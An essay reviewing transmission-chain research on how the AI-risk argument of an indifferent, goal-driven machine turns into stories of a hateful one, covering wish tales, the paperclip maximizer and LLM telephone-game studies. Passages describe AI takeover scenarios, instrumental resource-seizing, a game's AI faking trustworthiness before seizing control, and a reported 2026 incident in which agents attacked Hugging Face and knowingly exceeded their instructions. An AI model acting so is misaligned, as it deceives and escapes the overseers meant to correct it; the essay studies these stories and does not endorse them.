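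A content bias can affect what people choose to read, what they remember, and what they pass on. Stubbersfield (2022) reviewed the evidence on each stage in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* and suggested that some biases mainly affect attention and memory, while others mainly affect the decision to tell somebody.

Many of the experiments compare a frightening or peculiar text with a dull one. They provide limited evidence about AI stories, because neither the indifferent-goal argument nor the evil-machine story is dull, and both end in catastrophe. A content bias can explain why people replace the argument with the story only if it favors something that only the story has.

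### Bad news and unclear events

Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017), in *The sky is falling*, passed a story containing good, bad and ambiguous events along 92 chains of four people each. Retellers were more likely to keep the bad events than the good ones, and they interpreted the ambiguous events more negatively as the chains went on.

The result for unclear events matters more here because it shows people changing a message, not just forgetting parts of it. Suppose someone remembers that an AI cut off a city's electricity but has forgotten why. It could have been an accident, a calculation or an act of cruelty. If people treat this event as they treated the ones in the experiment, the darker readings should become more common further along the chain. But a darker reading need not make the AI malicious. A reteller who doubled the number of deaths would also make the story more negative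 while leaving the AI as indifferent as before.

Bebbington and colleagues showed participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety. They expected anxious people to favor bad news more strongly, but found no difference. The fear an AI story arouses may therefore do little by itself to make the next telling darker.

In *The sky is falling* (2017), Cognition and Culture's online discussion of the paper, Thomas Müller suspected that good events would also have beaten neutral ones, which the researchers hadn't compared. Piers Kelly wondered what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true. He argued that fiction needs a problem to be interesting, but people will tolerate a banal true story. Someone explaining Bostrom's views at dinner is making a claim about the real world, so by Kelly's reasoning the bias might be weaker there than in the experiment.

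Experiments on real risks give less reason for optimism. In the same discussion, James Winters described chains by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed on information about a risk. Negative statements traveled further than positive ones and made up a growing share of the message, although some people amplified the positive side instead. Thomas Hills and Robert Jagiello ran chains about dreaded risks, such as nuclear energy, and less dreaded ones, such as food additives. Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* quotes their suggestion that people near the end of a chain may have disregarded the positive side of balanced information because messages from peers carry more weight.

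If this is right, a list of myths about AI might have less effect on people who have already heard a frightening version from a friend. But the participants were weighing good and bad facts about a risk, while a list of myths is meant to get readers to accept a different motive for the same disaster.

### Danger, even when it is unlikely

Blaine and Boyer (2018) argued in *Origins of sinister rumors* that people prefer to pass on information about threats in particular, rather than bad news in general. According to the science website ACSH, the participants were a small number of paid volunteers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They read short descriptions of products such as hair dye, running shoes and acne medication, which included sentences about a danger.

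Participants in these chains selected which information to give to the next person rather than recalling it from memory, and they chose threats more often than positive, neutral or merely negative items. They preferred threats even when the text presented them as very unlikely. In a further study, people choosing which information to receive showed the same preference. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* calls the result about likelihood particularly surprising, since people might be expected to share whatever is most relevant or useful.

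This would help explain why stories of AI catastrophe spread even among people who think one is improbable. It doesn't obviously favor stories about evil machines over stories about indifferent ones, since both machines threaten the same people with the same death. Some readers might find a machine that hates people more threatening because it will never lose interest in them, while others might be more afraid of an indifferent one because it has no grievance that people could settle.

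### Stories about people dealing with each other

A machine that resents its makers has a relationship with them, and people remember relationships well. In 2006, Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Robin Dunbar tested this by passing texts along chains of four people, with ten chains in each experiment. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's dissertation from the University of Edinburgh, quotes their texts, which were about 60 words long. In the gossip text, a student called Nancy is having an affair with her married professor and becomes pregnant. This text survived retelling better than the other two, one of which gave ordinary facts about Nancy's life and the other facts about the city of Denver.

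That could have been because only the gossip told a story, so in a second experiment the researchers made every text describe a sequence of causes and effects. They also added a harmless encounter, in which Nancy gets lost on her way to a swimming pool and asks for directions. Retellers preserved this text about as well as the one about the affair, and preserved both better than the texts about Nancy oversleeping and about forest fires. Social interaction apparently helped retellers preserve a text, whether or not anything scandalous happened.

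If a story had needed scandal to be remembered, a hateful robot would have a clear advantage over Russell's coffee robot. But if any dealings between characters are enough, the coffee robot may qualify too, since it stops its owner from switching it off. Versions with no characters, such as Bostrom's theses in their abstract form, would be at a disadvantage. A social bias would therefore lead people to remember the robot and forget the orthogonality thesis, but it gives no reason to expect the robot to turn evil.

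The Edinburgh dissertation objected that the social text may have done better because it had a resolution. In that text Nancy reaches the swimming pool, whereas in the non-social one she oversleeps and misses her lecture. The dissertation's partial replication found no clear difference between social and non-social texts, but gossip did far better than the harmless encounter. This is unpublished student work and deserves less weight than the original study, but it disagrees with that study about whether scandal helps. If the dissertation is right, the hateful robot may have an advantage in retelling after all.

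In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) found that people recalled urban legends about social relationships more accurately than legends about survival. When 30 other participants chose which legends to read or pass on, they showed no significant preference for either kind.

### Does a machine with a mind still surprise anyone?

The anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who also worked on the threat study, proposed that people sort the world into a few basic categories, such as person, animal and object, and expect certain things of each. A minimally counterintuitive concept is an ordinary kind of thing with one or two properties that people don't expect it to have. An artifact with a mind is a standard example, because people expect a statue to be heavy and stay where it is, but not to listen to prayers. A computer that becomes conscious is also an artifact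 with a mind.

*Spreading non-natural concepts* (Barrett and Nyhof, 2001) tested whether people remember and pass on concepts better when those concepts break a basic expectation about their category. In one experiment, 48 American college students recalled such items from unfamiliar folk tales better than mundane ones. In another, 52 students passed on a written narrative, and these items survived better than common items or merely bizarre ones, which are very unusual but don't break any basic expectation about their category. The researchers repeated the result with spoken stories and found that it lasted for three months.

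Counterintuitive concepts seem to help memory only up to a point. Norenzayan and colleagues (2006) found that people remembered lists best when a few counterintuitive concepts were mixed in with mostly ordinary ones. The best-known Grimm tales fit this pattern, with two or three counterintuitive concepts each. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, note that people must already hold the ordinary expectations that a concept violates.

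This bias does not clearly favor stories of awakening. The AI in the indifferent-goal argument is also an artifact with a mental ability, since it plans. The 2007 surveys of mind perception suggest that a machine that feels violates expectations more strongly than one that only plans. But a planner without feelings could also be counted as two violations, because it is an object with a mind and that mind lacks half of its usual contents. Researchers would have to decide how to count violations before running an experiment, or almost any result would fit the theory.

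Barrett and Nyhof tested their students two decades before ChatGPT, when machines that could hold a conversation existed mostly in fiction, so their findings may not apply to people who talk to chatbots every day. But on Boyer's account, a talking computer might stay counterintuitive no matter how often someone uses one. As Stubbersfield points out, "counterintuitive" doesn't mean surprising. Everyone knows that ghosts walk through walls, but a ghost still violates the basic expectation that bodies can't.

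Upal and colleagues explain the advantage differently. They argue that people remember events that violated their expectations but made sense afterwards, in which case the advantage should fade with familiarity. It might fade faster for some ideas than for others. Most of the Prolific participants in the Sentience Institute's survey had talked with a robot or an AI, but few thought that sentient AI existed. For people like these, a computer that talks and makes plans may have become ordinary while one that suffers has not. Daily chatbot use could then favor the awakening story over the argument, because the AI in the argument would seem less remarkable. This is a guess, and it would be wrong if chatbot users also came to take machine feelings for granted.

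The advantage is also less reliable than the early experiments suggested. Later studies in Stubbersfield's review found that it depends on context and appears only if the strange element helps make the text coherent. If so, an awakening would be memorable when it explains why the machine attacked, but not when it is added to a story that is already complete. Counterintuitive concepts are also fairly rare in urban legends and online fake news, which both spread well without them.

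### The pull of the expected

People also tend to retell what they expected to hear. This seems to contradict the findings on counterintuitive concepts, and the evidence is mixed. Stubbersfield cites some analyses in which individuals remembered unexpected information slightly better, and one in which they remembered it slightly worse.

Kashima (2000) found that people early in a chain of retellings recalled information that contradicted a stereotype better than information that fitted it, but the information that fitted survived better over the whole chain. Hunzaker (2016) similarly found that stories started out accurate and became more conventional. Lyons and Kashima (2006) compared people who thought they were communicating with somebody to people who were only trying to remember, and found that only the communicators favoured stereotypical information. They may have relied on shared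 expectations because they wanted the next person to understand.

Of these results, this one comes closest to predicting that people will replace an indifferent machine with an evil one. If most people expect a dangerous machine to be hostile, they should remember an AI that kills while making paperclips well at first, because it is odd, and less well later for the same reason. But a listener who has spent years reading Russell may expect the indifferent machine, and would then be just as likely to drop the hatred from an evil-machine story.

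Attributing the argument to a famous philosopher may do little to keep it from changing as people retell it. In an experiment by Berl and colleagues, the kind of content in a story affected how well people passed it on more than the speaker's prestige did. However, prestige there meant a high-status regional accent, which is very different from holding a chair at Oxford.

### Retelling and sharing

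People can share a story online by pressing a button, without remembering or even understanding it. To see whether this matters, Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, used the same short stories to study both retelling and sharing. Each story had a neutral version and a version with a single negative, threatening or disgusting detail. In the neutral version of a story about a hospital outbreak, the disease spread when one person touched another. In the disgusting version, it spread through contaminated feces in the toilets.

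In the retelling experiment, 1,080 British participants formed chains of three, with 60 chains for each version. Coders checked how many of about ten pieces of information survived. In the sharing experiment, 1,200 other people said whether they would share each story. Half were asked to imagine posting anonymously on a large site such as Reddit, and the other half sharing with friends.

| Version with the added detail | Retold from memory | Shared anonymously | Shared with friends |
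|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Did better | Did better | Did better |
| Threatening | Did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Disgusting | No clear difference | Did worse | No clear difference |

Only negative content had an advantage in all three conditions. Acerbi suggests that content biases may be stronger when people retell a story than when they only share it, which would contradict the common view that social media are especially good at spreading the most lurid content. But he warns that the negative story differed more from its neutral version than the other stories did from theirs, which may have contributed to its advantage.

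In Acerbi's statistical model, the odds that someone would share a story anonymously were about 1.9 times as high for the negative version. If 20% of people would share the neutral version, about 32% would share the negative one, or 1.6 times as many. That is close to the invented 1.5-fold advantage in the earlier example of cultural selection. But Acerbi compared a negative story with a neutral one. The difference between a story about an AI that kills thousands out of hatred and one about an AI that kills thousands for electricity is probably smaller, because the deaths make both stories negative.

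The retelling results also depend on what the coders count. Acerbi scored the whole story, on the assumption that an attractive detail makes all of it more memorable. When he scored only the detail that differed between versions, negative content still did better, but the advantage for threat disappeared and one for disgust appeared. Similarly, making the machine in an AI story evil might help people remember the name of the city and the number of victims, but not the machine's hatred.

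The threat preference that Blaine and Boyer found in people's choices did not appear when Acerbi's participants decided what to share. The tasks differed, since Blaine and Boyer asked people to pick among items while Acerbi asked for a yes or no to a whole story. The audience may also matter. According to Stubbersfield, participants in *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* (2018), which Boyer co-authored, preferred to tell strangers positive stories and chose negative ones only for friends. In another experiment he reviews, negative content had an advantage only when the listener was absent, perhaps because people don't want to be known for bringing bad news.

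Columnists and anonymous posters don't face their audience in person, so if these results carry over, frightening versions of the AI argument should do better in print and online than in conversation. The preference for disgusting stories may also depend on context. In one study, American participants preferred to share disgusting stories, while Indian participants preferred happy and surprising ones.

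### Retellers who avoid the moral question

An evil machine gives a villain to a story that had no clear culprit. Breithaupt, Gardner and colleagues (2013), in *The Disappearance of Moral Choice in Serially Reproduced Narratives*, expected retellers to make a similar change to stories about small misdeeds. In one story, a student called Max is walking through a Chicago park to a job interview when he sees two kids steal an old man's umbrella and throw it into a bush. The story ends before Max steps in or walks on. The researchers predicted that retellers in some chains of retelling would demonize the kids and make Max intervene, while those in other chains would make the prank more harmless.

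The paper reports that polarization of this kind occurred but gives no figures. In 10 of 26 cases, however, Max's choice disappeared. In one version, the fifth in a chain of retellings, he keeps walking and wonders what kind of place he has come to. The boys in this version are "harassing" the old man and steal his backpack. The reteller has made them somewhat worse but relieved Max of any duty to intervene.

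Another story ends with a cashier, Jessica, noticing that her friend has hidden an apple in her bag. When both women had names, over half of the retellers added an ending in which Jessica let it pass, but 23 of 30 left the ending open when either woman narrated in the first person. None of the added endings had Jessica confront her friend.

These were small pilot studies, and the result depended on the offense. When the kids kept the umbrella, 12 of 14 retellers preserved Max's chance to intervene, although the researchers had only the first retellings of that version. A machine that kills thousands is far more serious than a stolen umbrella, so people might be less willing to excuse it. Still, the pilots are evidence against the assumption that retellers always want somebody to blame. They also suggest that a reteller might drop the people in the original argument who have a choice, such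 as engineers who could design the machine differently, and describe the disaster as if nobody could have prevented it. The three stories don't cover this change.

*Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game* (2018) reports a much larger experiment using three stories, each with seven endings that ranged from very predictable to very surprising. Over three retellings, people kept each story about as surprising as it had been, even when they changed or dropped the event that made it so. The surprise in the indifferent-goal argument is that a harmless task leads to disaster. A reteller who remembers being startled but has forgotten the task may replace it with something about as surprising, such as a computer that suddenly wakes up.

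### Two versions of one message

None of these experiments used an argument about AI, so they support only a prediction about the three stories. To test it, researchers would need two messages that differ only in the machine's motive. Here are two of exactly 60 words each, about the length of the texts about Nancy.

In the indifferent version, engineers build a computer to design better batteries, and it becomes better at planning than any person. The computer needs more electricity for its designs, and the engineers could switch it off. It has nothing against them, but they are in its way, so it locks them out and takes the city's power supply for its work. Thousands of people die.

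In the evil version, engineers built a computer to design better batteries, and it became better at planning than any person. It hated the people who used it and wanted them to suffer. The engineers were in its way because they could have switched it off. It locked them out and took the city's power supply out of spite. Thousands of people died.

Both versions have the same characters, deaths and opening, and neither mentions consciousness or a servant's resentment. The computer in the evil version presumably has feelings, since it hates, but leaving this unstated would let researchers see whether people add an awakening when they retell the story.

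| Bias | Prediction for retelling | Prediction for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative content | Evil version slightly ahead, because hatred is one more bad thing | Evil version slightly ahead |
| Threat | No difference, because the danger is the same | No difference |
| Social content | Little difference, unless open hostility counts for more than other dealings | Little difference |
| Counterintuitive concepts | Evil version ahead if a machine that hates is stranger than one that plans | Unclear |
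| Expected content | Indifferent version remembered well at first, evil version ahead later in the chain | Evil version ahead if sharers also prefer the expected |

Based on the table, the evil machine should have a smaller advantage than the separate experiments might suggest. Two of the best-known biases, for threats and for social content, favor all the versions almost equally. Either bias could still give AI stories of any kind a large advantage over, say, an article about battery prices.

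With 60 chains for each version, as in Acerbi's experiment, researchers could also estimate how often people turn one version into the other. In the earlier invented matrix, the rates were 20% toward the evil version and 5% back. At those rates, about 12 messages would change toward the evil version in the first retelling and about 3 would change back, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the expected counts would be about 6 and 3, and researchers would need many more chains to tell the rates apart.

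Many retellers will probably give no motive, as in much of the press coverage. The next person then has to interpret an unclear event, so the machine's hatred might not appear until the second or third retelling.

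## Wish tales and the paperclip maximizer as carriers of indifference

Indifference can survive retelling, as it has in wish tales, where a magical power carries out an order exactly and causes a disaster without meaning any harm. People have told such tales, including the story of King Midas, for about two thousand years. Writers on AI have borrowed them since at least 1960, and the best-known example in AI risk, a machine that turns the world into paperclips, has gradually come to resemble one.

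### Midas, the apprentice and the mill

Folklorists number recurring plots in the Aarne–Thompson–Uther (ATU) index, which has separate types for three tales that bear closely on AI.

The story of King Midas is tale type 775. In Ovid's version, the god Bacchus offers Midas a reward, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. Soon he can't eat or drink.

The sorcerer's apprentice is type 325*. In the earliest known version, by the second-century Greek writer Lucian, a young man overhears the spell that an Egyptian magician uses to make a wooden pestle fetch water. He can start the pestle but can't stop it, and when he splits it with an axe, both halves carry water. Goethe's 1797 poem replaces the pestle with a broom, and Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) casts Mickey Mouse as the apprentice.

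In tale type 565, "The Magic Mill", a mill grinds out whatever its owner asks for. In a Norwegian version, a skipper orders salt at sea without having learned how to stop the mill, and the salt sinks his ship. In the Grimms' version, a pot fills a town with porridge.

| Tale | What it carries of the argument | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| King Midas | A goal can leave out nearly everything a person cares about | An agent that plans, and any difficulty in undoing the wish |
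| Sorcerer's apprentice | A tireless worker ignores the people in its way and is hard to stop | Intelligence, and a reason to resist |
| Magic mill | No amount of output is ever enough | Planning, and any need for resources |

The tales of Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the salt mill all leave out the step about instrumental goals. The broom survives the axe by magic, whereas a capable planner would have hidden the axe beforehand. The mill makes salt out of nothing, so it never competes with anyone, but a machine that makes paperclips needs metal and electricity that people also use. Midas and the apprentice are also rescued, Midas when Bacchus tells him to wash the gift off in a river, and the apprentice when the magician comes home. In the indifferent-goal argument, the AI has good reason to prevent any such rescue.

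The tales did change over the centuries. Ovid's Midas has no daughter, but in the 1850s Nathaniel Hawthorne gave him one to turn to gold. Lucian's two water carriers became an army in *Fantasia*. These changes made the disasters worse, as we would expect from a bias towards negative content, but they did not make the gold or the brooms malicious. In *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, Rushkoff (1998) slips slightly in that direction by saying that the phantom army "pursues" Mickey. In the film, the brooms walk over him because he is between them and the cistern.

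### Wiener's bottles and Tegmark's ants

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, already used wish tales to explain machines when computers could barely play chess. His main worry was that a machine may act so fast that people don't know until too late when to turn it off. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that the sorcerer's apprentice survives only because his master returns in time, and that the boy might have drowned if he'd had to search the library for the right charm.

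Wiener's next example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It could bankrupt its owner by making unsalable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. This story had the factory, the dull product and the missing upper limit more than forty years before Bostrom wrote about paperclips, though the only harm in it is the owner's financial loss. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns from war games and wins on points but sacrifices national survival. He advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

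One of his own examples doesn't fit his claim that the magic in such tales is literal-minded. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him, which is plain malice. W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" fits better. A man wishes for £200 and gets it as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son. The son's death is how the wish is granted, an element missing from the Midas story.

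In the same short article, Wiener also compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who ends up dominating his Roman master, because complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. This is a very different story, close to one of rebellion, although Wiener mentions no resentment.

In an Edge.org conversation that included Pinker, Stuart Russell compared advanced AI to the tales of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which people get what they asked for instead of what they wanted. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls this the King Midas problem. Russell also gave a technical reason to expect it. A system that maximizes a score will often push anything the score leaves out to an extreme value.

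Suppose a bottle factory can use any or all of the ten units of water that a river carries each day, and each unit yields more bottles. If the factory is scored only on bottles, the best plan uses all ten units and leaves none for the town downstream. Leaving the town one unit would reduce the number of bottles, and the benefit to the town would not count toward the score. The factory and the town compete for the same water, whereas the story of the magic mill has no such competition for resources.

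Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, also used the Midas story, but added an example about ants. In an October 2015 interview, Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he gives a fuller version of the anthill example from the institute's list of myths. In it, the reader is running a hydroelectric plant that will bring green energy to a large region, and finds an anthill just before turning on the water.

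The anthill story differs from a wish tale because nobody gives a careless order and the dam works as intended. It illustrates the conflict over resources and puts the listener in the machine's position. Most people know what it is like to destroy an anthill without hating ants, so they can understand the point without imagining an alien mind. But the person who runs the dam is conscious, so the story shows only that harm doesn't require malice. The Future of Life Institute's list of myths therefore also needs the driverless car example to show that harm doesn't require consciousness.

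The image has changed very little. Stephen Hawking used almost the same anthill, including the green energy, when he answered questions on Reddit that month, and the institute's list repeated it in 2016. But these people knew one another's work and were probably copying, so their consistency shows little about how strangers would retell the story.

### How the paperclip machine acquired an order

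*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) imagines well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing an AI's goals. Although nobody in this version orders any paperclips, they end up with a machine whose top goal is to make them, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

According to *Squiggle Maximizer*, a LessWrong wiki article copied on GreaterWrong, many people took the paperclip maximizer to show that humans had given the AI the wrong goal, which researchers call an outer alignment failure. Eliezer Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which humans give the AI one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them. The wiki therefore renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer", after tiny molecular shapes that nobody would ask an AI to make.

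Yudkowsky's account calls for some caution because it is a recollection and the wiki has changed its explanation of where the idea came from. An edit recorded on the Alignment Forum shows that the article once traced the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003. Editors replaced this with a claim that Yudkowsky mentioned it first on a mailing list. Even if Yudkowsky remembers his own point correctly, Bostrom may have meant something different.

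The factory version comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI that manages a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom then considers the obvious remedy of asking for a fixed number. An AI that must make exactly a million paperclips might keep checking the count forever, and build ever more computers to make sure. In a wish tale, by contrast, a more careful wish would usually have prevented the disaster.

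Frank Lantz's browser game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) puts the player in the machine's place, as Tegmark did with the anthill. Players start by clicking a button to make paperclips one at a time. They win people's trust, partly by curing cancer and baldness, and exchange it for processors and memory. Then they release hypnotic drones, take control, and convert the Earth and eventually the universe into paperclips. Players need no ill will to do this, only a desire to see the number on the screen go up. The game covers instrumental goals and strategic good behavior more fully than any of the wish tales.

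By 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander could retell the example in a sentence or two. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, someone tells an AI to create as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the world into paperclips, killing everyone.

| Version | Malice | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2003 | None | A mistake in designing the AI's goals |
| Yudkowsky's later account | None | Internal processes that settled on an unintended goal |
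| Bostrom, 2014 | None | A goal assigned to a factory's AI |
| *Universal Paperclips*, 2017 | None | Unstated |
| Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | None | An order |

The machine never becomes hateful in any of these versions, but its goal increasingly comes from a foolish order. In attraction theory's terms, the wish tale looks like a second attractor, separate from the evil machine. Five hand-picked versions can't establish that, especially since Bostrom wrote two of them. The wiki's remark that many people made the same change is somewhat better evidence, because its editors saw a great many discussions of the example.

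The change matters because it suggests a different remedy. People can fix a careless order by writing a better one, but even a perfectly worded order could fail if training does not produce the goal they intended.

It also makes the argument easier to dismiss. The wiki acknowledges that turning the world into paperclips may seem more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence, because a machine clever enough to conquer the Earth would surely understand what its owner meant. The reply is that the machine can understand what its owner meant without having that as a goal, so it has no reason to change course. A listener who thinks of the machine as an obedient servant will find that reply odd, but it is easier to accept in Yudkowsky's version, where the machine isn't trying to obey anyone.

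### Paperclips after the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several writers invoked the paperclip machine rather than Skynet. A Chinese newspaper commentary, Huxiu's *AI自主发起攻击成“回形针”预演，建立安全护栏已刻不容缓* (2026), called the attack a real-life rehearsal of the "paperclip theory". It explains that the AI in Bostrom's example has a single goal and no malice, and treats anything in its way as something to remove. An Arabic news report, Arab48's *هجوم نموذج ذكاء اصطناعي يعيد الجدل* (2026), likewise says the attack revived the "paperclip dilemma". It cites MIT researcher Christian Catalini, who said the worry was that advanced systems would use unexpected means to reach their goals, not that machines would rebel.

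Other commentators rejected the Skynet comparison without mentioning paperclips. *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face*, an editorial in India's Mint, said there had been no "Skynet moment" because the models were pursuing goals they had been given in tests.

The evil machine also appeared in Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* (2026), which described a "malicious AI" escaping "right on script". Yet in describing the attack, Pueyo compares the AI to a student who finds the test too much work and steals the answers. In computer security, "malicious" often means little more than harmful, so the label may not describe a motive.

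These examples show that the paperclip machine is still used as an alternative to Skynet, but not which is more common. They also show an error typical of the wish tale. The Chinese commentary blamed an instruction that didn't state its limits. Hindustan Times' *Perils of independent, artificial minds* said that the models broke no rule, and Alexander wrote that in some sense the AI was only doing what it was told. But many of the agents knowingly exceeded their instructions, as METR later reported. David Berlind and Jamie Bartlett had also missed this.

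All five accounts make the same mistake, as they would if the wish tale had influenced them. But all five writers were working before METR's report, mostly from the same few disclosures, and this alone could explain why they agree. Alexander also goes further than the wish tale. He argues that companies now train AI systems to succeed at tasks, and that this training can give the systems goals of their own, which is closer to Yudkowsky's explanation than to a story about a foolish order.

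In September the example spread without any particular connection to the attack. On 12 September the science website IFLScience published *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips Could End Up Killing* (2026), with a subheading saying that an AI doesn't have to be evil to destroy us. Above the text was a picture of a robot army, with a caption about "robot overlords". Later that day a Greek technology site published *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες* (Amprazis, 2026), whose headline describes an AI that "just wants" to make paperclips. The Greek news site Proto Thema used nearly the same headline as IFLScience and called the goal "seemingly innocent". If the Greek items are retellings of the English one, as the wording suggests, the AI's indifference survived translation, while the robots remained confined to the picture.

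### What keeps the hatred out

The gold, the water, the salt, the dam and the paperclips all give a listener something concrete to remember as the reason for the harm. A listener who remembers the paperclips knows why the machine killed everyone and doesn't need to invent a grudge. Skynet has no stated aim beyond survival, which makes it easier to imagine one. The news items from 2026 kept the paperclips, although the wiki had replaced them with squiggles by 2023. An object that people can picture may spread more easily than a more accurate one they can't, but the paperclips had also been in circulation for twenty years longer.

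The paperclip maximizer's single goal probably also helps retellings keep the machine indifferent. If its only goal is to make paperclips, it can't also seek revenge, so a reteller would have to drop the main point of the story to add hatred.

A human mistake seems less important. Kurt Gray and his colleagues proposed that people search for a wrongdoer, and a mistake could satisfy that search by giving listeners somebody to blame. But the anthill story remains about indifference without any mistake. And Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI that hacked bank accounts much more than the user who had asked it for money. The mistake may better explain why the paperclip story turns into a wish tale than why it stays free of malice.

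Stuart and Kneer's groundwater study is a fairly close test of how an audience responds to this kind of story. Most participants didn't see malice in the robot, but they weren't asked to retell the story. A retelling experiment could use three versions of the same disaster, in which the machine makes paperclips, squiggles, or an unspecified product, and count how often the retellings of each version attribute hatred to the machine.

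### The trouble with stationery

According to the wiki, paperclips seemed suitable partly because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. The choice has also drawn jokes and criticism. IFLScience joked that some AIs "might just want to make office equipment", and Alexander writes that the example has been "something of a whipping boy" in AI safety circles for five years. Critics there objected that real failures would be more complicated and that language models imitate people and have no such goals.

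*A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, opens with an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and an Earth full of paper clip factories. It quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, who called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" that appeals to a "childish style of thinking". He was not singling out paperclips, but listing them beside nuclear war probably made the arguments harder to take seriously. The Los Angeles Times carried the same report as *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), and its headline mentioned nuclear war and bioweapons but not paperclips.

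Erik J. Larson makes a more serious complaint in *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026). He places Bostrom's example in a long line of thought experiments, including Einstein's ride alongside a beam of light, and argues that it reveals less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. His complaint is fair against anyone who treats the paperclip machine as a forecast. But Bostrom offered it to show what is possible, and a made-up case can do that without showing that the outcome is likely. If Larson is right that the example reveals our fears, people can evidently fear a machine that has no malice toward them.

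The same report quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its handling of AI risk and found it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" for how AI would end humanity. The paperclip maximizer is a specific scenario that is easy to convey, but even Bostrom doesn't expect it to happen.

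## Language models as tellers of stories about AI

Many readers now meet arguments like Bostrom's in summaries written by language models instead of people. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next. That text includes Bostrom's papers, but also the film plots and newspaper articles that replace his argument with another story, so a model could pass on human habits of retelling without having a human mind. Many of these stories are also about language models, and some researchers worry that a model trained on stories about treacherous computers will behave like those computers.

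### Telephone games between machines

The first experiments of this kind used models that AI companies have long since replaced. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT texts from five earlier experiments on people, including the one about the student's affair with her professor. They asked it to summarize each text, fed the summary back with the same instruction, and did this three times per chain, with five chains for each experiment. They had registered their predictions in advance.

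| Content that survived better | Compared with | Estimated advantage in the share retained |
|---|---|---|
| Threats from a product | Other facts about it | 52 percentage points |
| Social events | Non-social events | 32 points |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 points |
| Negative, social or biologically strange parts of a myth | Other parts | 8 points |
| Details that fit a gender stereotype | Details that contradict it | 6 points |

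The model also tended to retell ambiguous events as negative ones. In one story, a man takes an old woman's bag, which could be help or theft. By the end of the chain of retellings, most details like this had taken on the worse of their two meanings.

Because language models did not evolve under threat from predators, Acerbi and Stubbersfield conclude that the model's preferences must come from its training text, which people had already filled with the kinds of content they like to pass on. The result therefore reflects human preferences and is not independent support for the human findings. Unlike people in the original experiment, the model kept gossip better than harmless encounters. It also favored stereotypes from the first step, whereas people do so only later in a chain.

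Most of the change happened in the first summary, so a single request for a shorter version of the AI argument could cause much of the distortion. But a summary mostly removes things. The model in this experiment might well have dropped the sentence saying that a dangerous computer has nothing against anyone, but it had much less opportunity to add that the computer hates us.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, gave models more freedom. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps each, using six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text received, writing a new text inspired by it, or continuing it. Software scored every text for rude or abusive language, positive tone, reading difficulty and length.

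To find an attractor, Perez and colleagues fitted a straight line that predicts a text's score at the end of a chain from its score at the start:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score.

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*), which they call the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. The invented matrix for human retellers has the same form. The next share of indifferent versions is 0.05 plus 0.65 times the present share, so the attractor is at 0.05/0.35, or 1/7, and its strength is 0.35 per retelling.

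All 72 combinations of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense, but the definition is broad. Even a line with a slope of 0.95 would count, with a strength of only 0.05. The differences in strength are more informative. Continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing it the weakest, so a model's own tendencies seem to affect the text more when the instructions are less restrictive. Abusive language had the strongest attractor of the four properties, at a level near zero. One model wrote less abusively than another after the first step but more abusively after the ninth, which a test of single answers would have missed.

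However, a score for abusive language does not measure a story's plot. A story in which a polite computer exterminates humanity out of hatred could score close to zero. An earlier paper by Perez, Léger and colleagues (2024), *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models*, which they present as preliminary, did examine invented stories. In one chain of 50, the word "magic" survived almost throughout, and the stories from about the 14th to the 41st were much alike. The researchers suggest using such chains to generate hypotheses about human culture, but warn that the models mainly represent Western culture.

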